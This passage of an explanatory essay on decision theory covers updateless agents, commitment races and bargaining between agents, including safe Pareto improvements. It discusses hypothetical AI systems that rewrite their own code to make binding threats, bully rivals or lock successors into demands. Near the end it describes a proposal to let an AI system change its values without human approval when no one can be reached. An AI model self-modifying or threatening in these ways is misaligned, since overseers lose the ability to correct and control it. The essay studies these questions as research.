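An open-minded Alice swerves, while a closed-minded Alice dares and risks a crash. Open-mindedness also differs from ordinary updating. If Alice's revised probability for crazy predictors is only 0.05, the plan to dare is worth 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 90 = 5. She then dares even though she has just seen the predictor dare and will crash, whereas an agent that chose by its latest beliefs would swerve.

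Alice's open-mindedness lets a normal predictor exploit her. He can foresee that daring will make her think of crazy predictors and swerve, so he dares. She gets 0, whereas a closed-minded Alice would have got 10. The post considers a third kind of agent, which keeps its old plan whenever revising it would let someone exploit it like this. In this example, that agent acts like the closed-minded one, and its expected payoff is −10 under the revised prior. The post therefore favors the open-minded agent, despite the risk of exploitation.

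Daniel Kokotajlo, who has written about agents that race to commit themselves, objected that agents can influence what others become aware of. Someone could threaten an open-minded agent, knowing that it had never considered the threat and would give in once it did. The reply in defense of the post was that the agent is no worse off than if it had been fully aware from the start. A fully aware Alice with the same probabilities would also swerve, and a normal predictor would take advantage of her too. So other agents can gain only by telling her things she would have wanted to know beforehand.

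This answer is convincing only if the revised prior is sensible. Alice should swerve if she gives crazy predictors a probability above 0.1, so a predictor gains if he can get her to slightly overestimate that probability. The post mentions two principles for setting it, but neither is a reliable guide. The principle of indifference would give normal and crazy predictors a probability of one half each, which the post calls unrealistic. Under "reverse Bayesianism", a new possibility should not change the ratios between the probabilities of the old ones. If Alice thought rain twice as likely as snow, she should still think so after learning that hail exists. But she still has no guidance on how likely hail is, and critics add that a discovery can sometimes be evidence about the old possibilities.

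Mathematical discoveries make the revision harder. Suppose an agent learns of a conjecture and its proof at the same time. To be open-minded and updateless about logic, it would have to work out what probability it should have given the conjecture before seeing the proof. One of the post's defenders conceded in the discussion that nobody knows how to assign such probabilities, but thought this was a problem for every theory that uses a logical prior.

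An open-minded agent might also want to become closed-minded. The post gives three possible reasons. Staying open-minded may take more computation, the agent may expect to acquire beliefs or preferences that it now rejects, or others may find a closed-minded policy easier to predict. The agent in the two-task example had this last reason for committing to X.

### Being wrong about mathematics forever

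Cole Wyeth argues in *Existing UDTs test the limits of Bayesianism (and consistency)* (2025) that UDT takes a reasonable demand for consistency too far. Bayesians want an agent's beliefs to fit together, and to change in a way that fits its old beliefs and new evidence. Wyeth accepts this, but points out that a prior is just a mistaken belief unless it captures something about reality. Bayesians can usually tolerate a poor prior because evidence corrects it. Suppose an agent is 99% sure of a false hypothesis, and each observation is ten times as likely if the hypothesis is false. After four observations, the agent is 99% sure the hypothesis is false.

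An updateless agent's beliefs improve in the same way, but its choices still depend on the old prior. Suppose its early self was 99% sure that the millionth digit of pi is odd, when in fact it is even. By that prior, paying Omega is worth

0.99 × $10,000 − 0.01 × $100 = $9,899

If Omega comes back every day with the same digit, the agent pays every day and loses $36,500 a year, even though it can check the digit in seconds and knows that no prize will ever come. Wyeth writes that an agent may "follow a stupid strategy forever" because it was once wrong about maths.

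Wyeth spent a week asking supporters of UDT how early the prior should be, and found that they disagreed. The most extreme answer is that it should date from before the agent existed, in case someone examined the agent's code when deciding whether to create it. The agent would then have to choose its commitments knowing only what pure reason can establish about the universe. A later starting point is safer, but then the agent could simply make its commitments at that time. Wyeth thinks the real reason to commit retroactively is that no agent has time to consider every possible commitment at birth. On this view, UDT is partly a theory about limited computing power, even though its usual models omit such limits.

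Wyeth's alternative is known as "Son of EDT". The agent follows evidential decision theory, but uses it to choose a policy to commit to, based on everything it knows at the time. It would do well in Newcomb-like problems it expected to face, and Wyeth thinks that is all one can reasonably ask. It would also use the mathematics it had learned so far, which may be a lot, because it might need that much to see that it should commit itself at all.

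Son of EDT would refuse to pay in a mugging that it had not anticipated. It could also make the same mistakes as UDT if it rewrote itself as soon as it was switched on. Wyeth compares this to handing a newborn agent a screwdriver, and says it is unsafe unless someone can undo the damage and restart the agent. The theory is also untidy, because the agent may modify itself repeatedly and end up with a policy nobody understands. He leaves open that a prior could rescue UDT by making nearly every commitment look bad until the agent has become smart.

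### When one agent can trust another

An agent can safely leave choices to a later self that it trusts. Demski and colleagues define trust as follows: one agent trusts another if, given the chance to modify the other, it would prefer not to. Trust in this sense is always relative to a particular set of possible modifications. The definition applies to an agent's earlier and later selves, to people deciding whether to rely on an AI, and to an AI that lets people switch it off.

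Their proof that a UDT 1.1 agent has no reason to rewrite itself involves little trust, because that agent chooses its whole policy in a single calculation. They therefore prove a second result for UDT 1.0, which chooses each response when it is needed. Suppose the agent can rewrite itself now so that it will give a certain response later. The argument then goes roughly as follows:

1. Forcing the later response is worth the same as doing something that looks identical from outside and then giving that response freely.
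2. This can't be worth more than the best possible combination of a present action and a later response.
3. The agent knows that its later self will choose by the rule of UDT 1.0, and it expects a choice made by that rule to be worth at least as much as the response in the best combination.
4. So the agent can do at least as well by taking the best ordinary action now and leaving its later self free.

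The agent doesn't need to know what its later self will choose, which makes this result more relevant to bounded agents than the first. But the third step makes a strong assumption, which Demski and his co-authors compare to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what the move is. A weak early self usually can't estimate so well how good a stronger successor's choice will be. Their proof also limits each modification to a single response, and they expect that learning agents will always need some limit, because an agent can't learn from experience whether a permanent change was a good idea when its consequences never end.

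The proof also leaves open whether the prior is any good, because it shows only that the later self meets the earlier self's standards. If those standards include a mistake about pi, the later self inherits it. Demski and Soto tried to build a form of UDT on logical induction that would handle such mistakes, but Demski and his co-authors say the result was "not a very good one" and did not lead to a proof of trust.

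Demski wrote in 2026 that UDT needs a prior that the decision problem does not supply. He considered this a small drawback for an agent whose design already includes a prior, but a large one for an agent whose basic concepts can change, as they might when people and AI systems have to decide whether to trust each other. One remedy he suggests is for the agent to keep its prior alongside its current beliefs, so that both can change as it learns new concepts. He notes that this would be a form of open-minded updatelessness.

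Demski also sketches how an agent could consistently refuse to pay Omega. An agent may be unsure what it ultimately cares about, and it could treat the outcome of Omega's coin toss as part of that question. If it cares only about the real world, it learns which world that is when it finds out how the coin landed, and it has no reason to pay for a benefit in the other one. An agent that cares equally about both possibilities still has a reason to pay. Demski has not worked out the details, but on this approach the agent's values help determine which facts it should react to.

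## Commitment races between agents

The agent in the two-task example had a reason to commit but no rival, because its partner only wanted to know what to prepare for. When two parties want different things and both can commit, each may gain by committing first. Daniel Kokotajlo's *The Commitment Races problem* (2019) argues that this incentive can push agents to commit before they have thought properly, sometimes with disastrous results for everyone.

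### Bullies and cowards

Kokotajlo's argument is about agents he calls consequentialists, in the narrow sense that they choose actions entirely by expected consequences and don't care how the present situation arose. Faced with a credible threat, such an agent compares the consequences of giving in with those of resisting, and ignores the malice behind the threat. Kokotajlo therefore calls these agents cowards. He also calls them bullies, because they will threaten anyone who seems likely to give in and unlikely to retaliate.

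The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. An agent of this kind adapts to every commitment it knows about.
2. Whoever commits first can therefore pick a commitment that makes the agent behave as they want.
3. So each agent wants to commit before it learns what the others have committed to.
4. Agents that are not logically omniscient make better commitments if they think for longer, but longer thought may also reveal the others' commitments.
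5. Each agent therefore has a reason to stop thinking and commit sooner than would be best for all of them together.

"First" refers here to logical time, not to the clock.

An agent that adopts UDT is still in the race. Kokotajlo writes that "going updateless is like making a bunch of commitments all at once", so an agent has a reason to go updateless early, while its prior is still poor. He compares the situation to the centipede game, in which two players take turns and a pot of money grows each time one of them passes. Both do well if they keep passing, but each wants to take the pot just before the other does.

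He grants that reputation usually restrains people. A child who hands over lunch money to one bully can expect more bullies, so even a coward may resist. He expects this restraint to be weaker among advanced AI systems, which could make lasting commitments by altering their own code and might be harder to retaliate against. As a toddler, a friend of his used to threaten to hold her breath until her parents gave her candy, but fortunately she could not bind herself to do it.

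### A game of Chicken

An illustration with invented numbers shows how strong the incentive is. In this game of Chicken, each driver's payoff is as follows:

| | Rival goes straight | Rival swerves |
|---|---|---|
| Driver goes straight | −10 | 2 |
| Driver swerves | −1 | 0 |

A driver can commit blindly to going straight, or wait and see what the rival has done. A driver who waits will swerve if the rival has committed. Suppose both swerve if both wait. Let p be the probability that the rival commits blindly.

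Committing blindly causes a crash with probability p and otherwise makes the rival swerve, so it is worth

2(1 − p) − 10p = 2 − 12p

Waiting costs 1 if the rival has committed and nothing otherwise, so it is worth −p. Committing is better when

2 − 12p > −p

which means that p must be below 2/11, or about 18%.

If nobody else commits blindly, a driver gains 2 by doing so, so drivers who follow their incentives won't all keep waiting. As more of them commit, committing pays less, and the advantage disappears when p reaches 2/11. Each driver then averages −2/11, or about −0.18, and about 3% of meetings end in a crash. If everybody had waited, each driver would have got 0.

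Mistaken beliefs can lead to far worse outcomes. Suppose each driver thinks there is a 10% chance that the other will commit blindly. Each expects a payoff of 0.8 from committing and −0.1 from waiting, so both commit and crash. Learning more about the rival would make a crash less likely. But a driver known to look first and swerve if necessary gives the rival a better reason to commit.

Making the crash worse doesn't remove the incentive to commit. If the payoff from a crash is −C instead of −10, the threshold is 2/(C + 1), which is about 2% when C is 100, so a driver who is sure enough that the rival will wait should still commit. Letting two drivers who both wait toss a coin to decide who swerves doesn't remove the incentive either. Each would average 0.5, and with the crash payoff at −10, the threshold would fall only to 1/7, or about 14%.

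One reader of Kokotajlo's post proposed wearing a blindfold, since a driver gains nothing by throwing away the steering wheel if the other driver can't see it. But two blindfolded drivers still have to choose whether to swerve, and the calculation is the same, except that p is now the probability that the rival goes straight. Kokotajlo replied that wearing a blindfold is rather like making a commitment, because the driver has decided to act on prior beliefs alone.

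### Incompatible notions of fairness

Agents can also come into conflict because of commitments they meant to be purely defensive. In Kokotajlo's example, two AI systems think for a while about commitment races and then modify themselves to punish heavily anyone who bullies them. One counts it as bullying to demand more than the Nash bargaining solution, the division that maximises the product of the two parties' gains. The other uses the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, which gives each party the same fraction of its maximum possible gain. When they meet years later, their commitments lock them into war.

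To see how the two standards can clash, suppose there are 12 units of some resource. Each unit is worth 1 to whoever gets it, but agent B has no use for more than 6, and neither agent gets anything without an agreement. The Nash solution gives each agent 6, which maximizes the product of their gains. A could gain at most 12 and B at most 6, so the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives them 8 and 4, two thirds of their respective maximums. If A has committed to the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution and B to the Nash solution, A demands 8 units and B demands 6, which is 2 more than there are, and each regards the other's demand as bullying.

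Derek Parfit described a similar conflict in 1984. Two people share a desert island and can read each other's dispositions. One becomes someone who always carries out threats, and uses a bomb to enslave the other. The other then becomes someone who always ignores threats, which should end the slavery because threats no longer work. But the bomb's owner forgets this and makes the usual threat to get a coconut. The other ignores it, the owner carries it out, and both die. Parfit thought it was rational to acquire the disposition to ignore threats, but irrational to act on it when the final threat came.

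*Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* (2023) argues that clever agents can end up at war even when both would prefer almost any settlement, because a conflict can be worth risking beforehand even if everyone regrets it afterwards. The two drivers who each saw a 10% chance of a crash were in this position.

### Thinking too long and binding too soon

When Kokotajlo first learned about updatelessness, he resolved to be updateless from then on. He later wrote that he was glad he couldn't bind himself, because every version he knew of would have led to some disastrous behaviour.

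In later discussion he described a trade-off between committing early, when an agent may commit to something foolish, and committing late, when it may lack a commitment at the time it needs one. Choosing the stage in policy selection involves this trade-off.

Applying commitments retroactively doesn't avoid the trade-off, because the agent still has to decide how much its imagined earlier self knew. An earlier self that knew threats would come whatever it did might have planned to give in to them.

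His suggested remedy is a modest early commitment to keep learning but avoid thinking much about what exploitative agents might do, at least until the agent has found a good way to bargain. In Drescher's problem, the agent would choose a box before simulating the predictor. The idea is promising where an agent can separate general learning from learning about its rivals, but this is difficult with game theory, much of which is about what rivals will do.

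Kokotajlo became fairly optimistic overall, though he still treated the problem as a priority. He pointed out that threats waste resources when many other agents resist exploitation, so agents can have an incentive not to bully. Wei Dai, who had thought about the problem on and off since 2009, was less sure that a good solution exists even in theory.

### Whether there is any hurry

*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025), where ASI means artificial superintelligence, denies that agents have to rush. On this view, an agent only has to commit before it reads the other party's commitment and before its own reasoning becomes too long for the other party to simulate. Neither deadline is urgent, and the agent can think as long as it likes about what to commit to, provided it doesn't simulate the other party first.

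This removes the hurry but leaves both parties committing blindly, and in Chicken they crash if both have chosen to go straight. The post therefore relies on commitments that come in degrees. Two parties each decide, without looking, what share of a pie to claim. Suppose each claims 51%. Each has also committed to destroy whatever the other takes above 49%, and then a further 0.5% of the pie for every 1% by which its own share falls short of 51%. If x is the percentage each ends up with, then

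x = 49 − ½(51 − x)

so x is 47. They lose 6% of the pie between them, which is much better than a war.

The second penalty discourages greed. Without it, a party could claim 70%, hoping the other would ask for only 30%, and still keep 49% if the other asked for more. But the penalty also sharply reduces what both parties get when their claims overlap a lot. For example, two parties that each claim 60% end up with 20% each. The scheme works well only if the parties already have similar ideas of a fair share.

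The post's author soon lost confidence in the larger argument, partly because an agent might accidentally imagine its rival accurately enough for the rival to influence it. A more serious problem was that some rivals might already have committed to an ultimatum without foreseeing how the agent would respond. Yielding to them seems harmless, since it can't have encouraged them, but if agents do yield, issuing an ultimatum early and without much thought can be a winning strategy again. The author now defends only the claim that graded penalties stop a small overlap from escalating.

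In *A high-level model of AI bargaining* (2026), Anthony DiGiovanni of the Center on Long-Term Risk also treats deliberate ignorance as a bargaining move. Alice may want to use a sophisticated program that she can't yet credibly commit to. Meanwhile, Bob might commit to high demands to influence her. She can discourage him by making herself unable to learn of his commitment. The danger is that Bob may do the same. The 2025 argument is right that agents don't need to rush to commit, but they still have to decide what to do without knowing what their rivals have done.

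### Commitments with a delay

Another proposal would let parties withdraw their commitments during a fixed delay before they become binding. The parties register their commitments with a shared system, such as a blockchain or a powerful international body, which records the time. Each party submits its final decision in a scrambled form that nobody can read until the delay is over, so nobody can gain by proving its resolve early. A party may make its decision depend on another's only if its own commitment becomes binding after the other's.

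Suppose Alice commits to going straight and Bob does the same a second later, before he has seen her commitment. Bob can then submit the decision "if Alice does not withdraw, I withdraw". Alice keeps her commitment and Bob swerves, so with the payoffs above, Alice gets 2 and Bob gets −1 instead of −10 each. Committing first is still an advantage, but nearly simultaneous commitments no longer have to end in a crash. The delay also gives the parties time to notice that two complicated commitments conflict.

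Bob could still refuse to withdraw, perhaps to build a reputation for ruthlessness. The system also fails if agents can make equally credible commitments elsewhere, so nearly everyone would have to use it. And it needs a common clock, so it doesn't help agents that influence each other only by predicting each other.

If an agent promises to back down when demands conflict, a rival that knows of the promise can safely demand more. The Center on Long-Term Risk considers two AI systems that each lock a successor into demanding 60% of a resource before either can verify what the other has done. Each could have promised to withdraw on finding a conflict, but may prefer an unconditional demand so that its rival can't exploit the promise.

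DiGiovanni makes the same point about looking first in *Taboo "equilibrium"*. If Bob reads Alice's program before choosing his own, he can avoid a clash, so Alice has a reason to write a program that demands more from anyone who looked. DiGiovanni concludes that theorists should not assume that advanced agents will reach an equilibrium, because doing so requires accurate beliefs about each other, which the agents may have good reason not to form.

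### Making unfair demands unprofitable

Eliezer Yudkowsky thinks that commitment races occur only between agents that respond foolishly to a rival who appears committed. His example is the ultimatum game, in which two players can share $10 but get nothing if they fail to agree. Suppose he thinks $5 each is fair and the other player demands $6. He would agree with a probability slightly below 5/6. The demand is then worth slightly less than

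5/6 × $6 = $5

so the other player gains nothing by making it, however early they committed to it. Yudkowsky gets about $3.33 on average instead of the $4 he could have had by always agreeing. An honest disagreement about fairness would also cost the two of them only a sixth of the money.

Kokotajlo agreed that this was sensible, but said that an agent that reasons this way is not a consequentialist in his sense. He also said he was not confident that people would build AI systems that reason like this.

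A commenter in a discussion with Martín Soto proposed something similar for programs that play Chicken. The programs first look for a joint policy that both consider fair, such as a coin toss to decide who swerves. In the illustration above, the coin toss is worth 0.5 to each. If the rival has committed to going straight, the program sometimes goes straight too, just often enough that the rival earns less than it would from the coin toss. When the program goes straight with probability r, the rival averages 2 − 12r, which is below 0.5 if r is above 1/8.

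At r = 1/8, the program averages about −2.1 against such a rival, whereas it would lose only 1 by swerving. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how many rivals the policy deters. Suppose a fraction h of them foresee the program's policy and agree to the coin toss because bullying doesn't pay, while the others go straight whatever the program does. If the program always swerved, all of them would go straight and it would get −1. Punishing them is better if

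0.5h − 2.125(1 − h) > −1

or h is above 3/7, about 43%.

Soto doubted that an agent can count on having so many responsive rivals. A rival might adopt the same kind of policy and punish anyone whose idea of fairness differs too much from its own. The program and the rival would then be trying to change each other's behaviour. Yudkowsky answered that sufficiently smart agents would play in a way that gives nobody a reason to outwit them like this. Soto accepted that they could, but saw no reason to expect most of them to start with beliefs that lead them to play that way.

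### Safe Pareto improvements

Another approach leaves the parties' demands unchanged and tries to make a clash less harmful. *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (DiGiovanni, 2026) sets out the Center's plan for studying this approach. A safe Pareto improvement changes how the parties bargain so that all of them are better off, whatever strategies they would otherwise have used, and it doesn't require them to agree on what is fair.

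The idea comes from Oesterheld and Conitzer's *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (2022), in which two countries leave a dispute to representatives. War remains possible by default, because even brilliant strategists may not settle on the same outcome. The Center's agenda describes three ways to reduce the damage:

- **Simulated conflict.** The parties bargain as before, but if they fail to agree, they simulate a war and honour its result instead of fighting.
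- **Surrogate goals.** An agent gives its successor a new goal, one that it doesn't itself care about, so that others will threaten that goal instead. The successor gives in as readily as it would have done to an ordinary threat, but if someone carries out the threat, the original goal survives.
- **Renegotiation.** One party demands 50% of the influence over a new AI system's values. The other demands 80% and will set off a doomsday device if refused. Both programs add that, if the other side has a similar clause, they will fall back on a struggle without the device.

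The main danger is that parties will demand more when they know that failure is less harmful. If the two drivers replace the crash with a penalty of 3 each and commit blindly as often as before, both are better off. But the threshold 2/(C + 1) rises from 2/11 to ½. If they commit more often until committing has no advantage, each averages −0.5, worse than the −0.18 they averaged when the penalty for a crash was 10.

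A party may therefore join only if the other's demands don't rise. The agenda includes two versions of this condition. Participation independence requires a party to make the same demands it would have made if the other had not taken part. Foreknowledge independence also requires these to match the demands it would have made if it had known beforehand that the other would not take part. A driver who commits more often because they expect only a penalty can meet the first condition but not the second. The Center has not settled which is necessary.

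DiGiovanni and two colleagues proved in 2024 that, under certain assumptions, each agent will prefer to use a particular improvement of this kind, which guarantees that no agent does worse than if it had given in completely. The proof assumes that the agents commit independently of each other, that each can verify how the other's program would have responded to different programs, and that neither expects a party that opts out to punish it for taking part. The first assumption excludes much of what happens in a race, where an agent may announce its commitment in order to influence the other's. Unpublished work suggests that the main argument holds without this assumption, but the Center has yet to check this. The Center's 2026 research list also includes an analysis of three remaining obstacles: the incentive to demand more, the fear of what taking part will signal, and disagreement over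 which improvement to use.

Timing also remains a problem because, according to the agenda, surrogate goals arguably work only if an agent adopts them before making any other bargaining commitment. A hasty commitment or a well-meant safety rule could rule them out. For example, developers might forbid an AI system to change its values without human approval, and a war might then leave no humans to give it. The agenda suggests allowing the system to adopt surrogate goals without approval when it can't reach anyone to ask.
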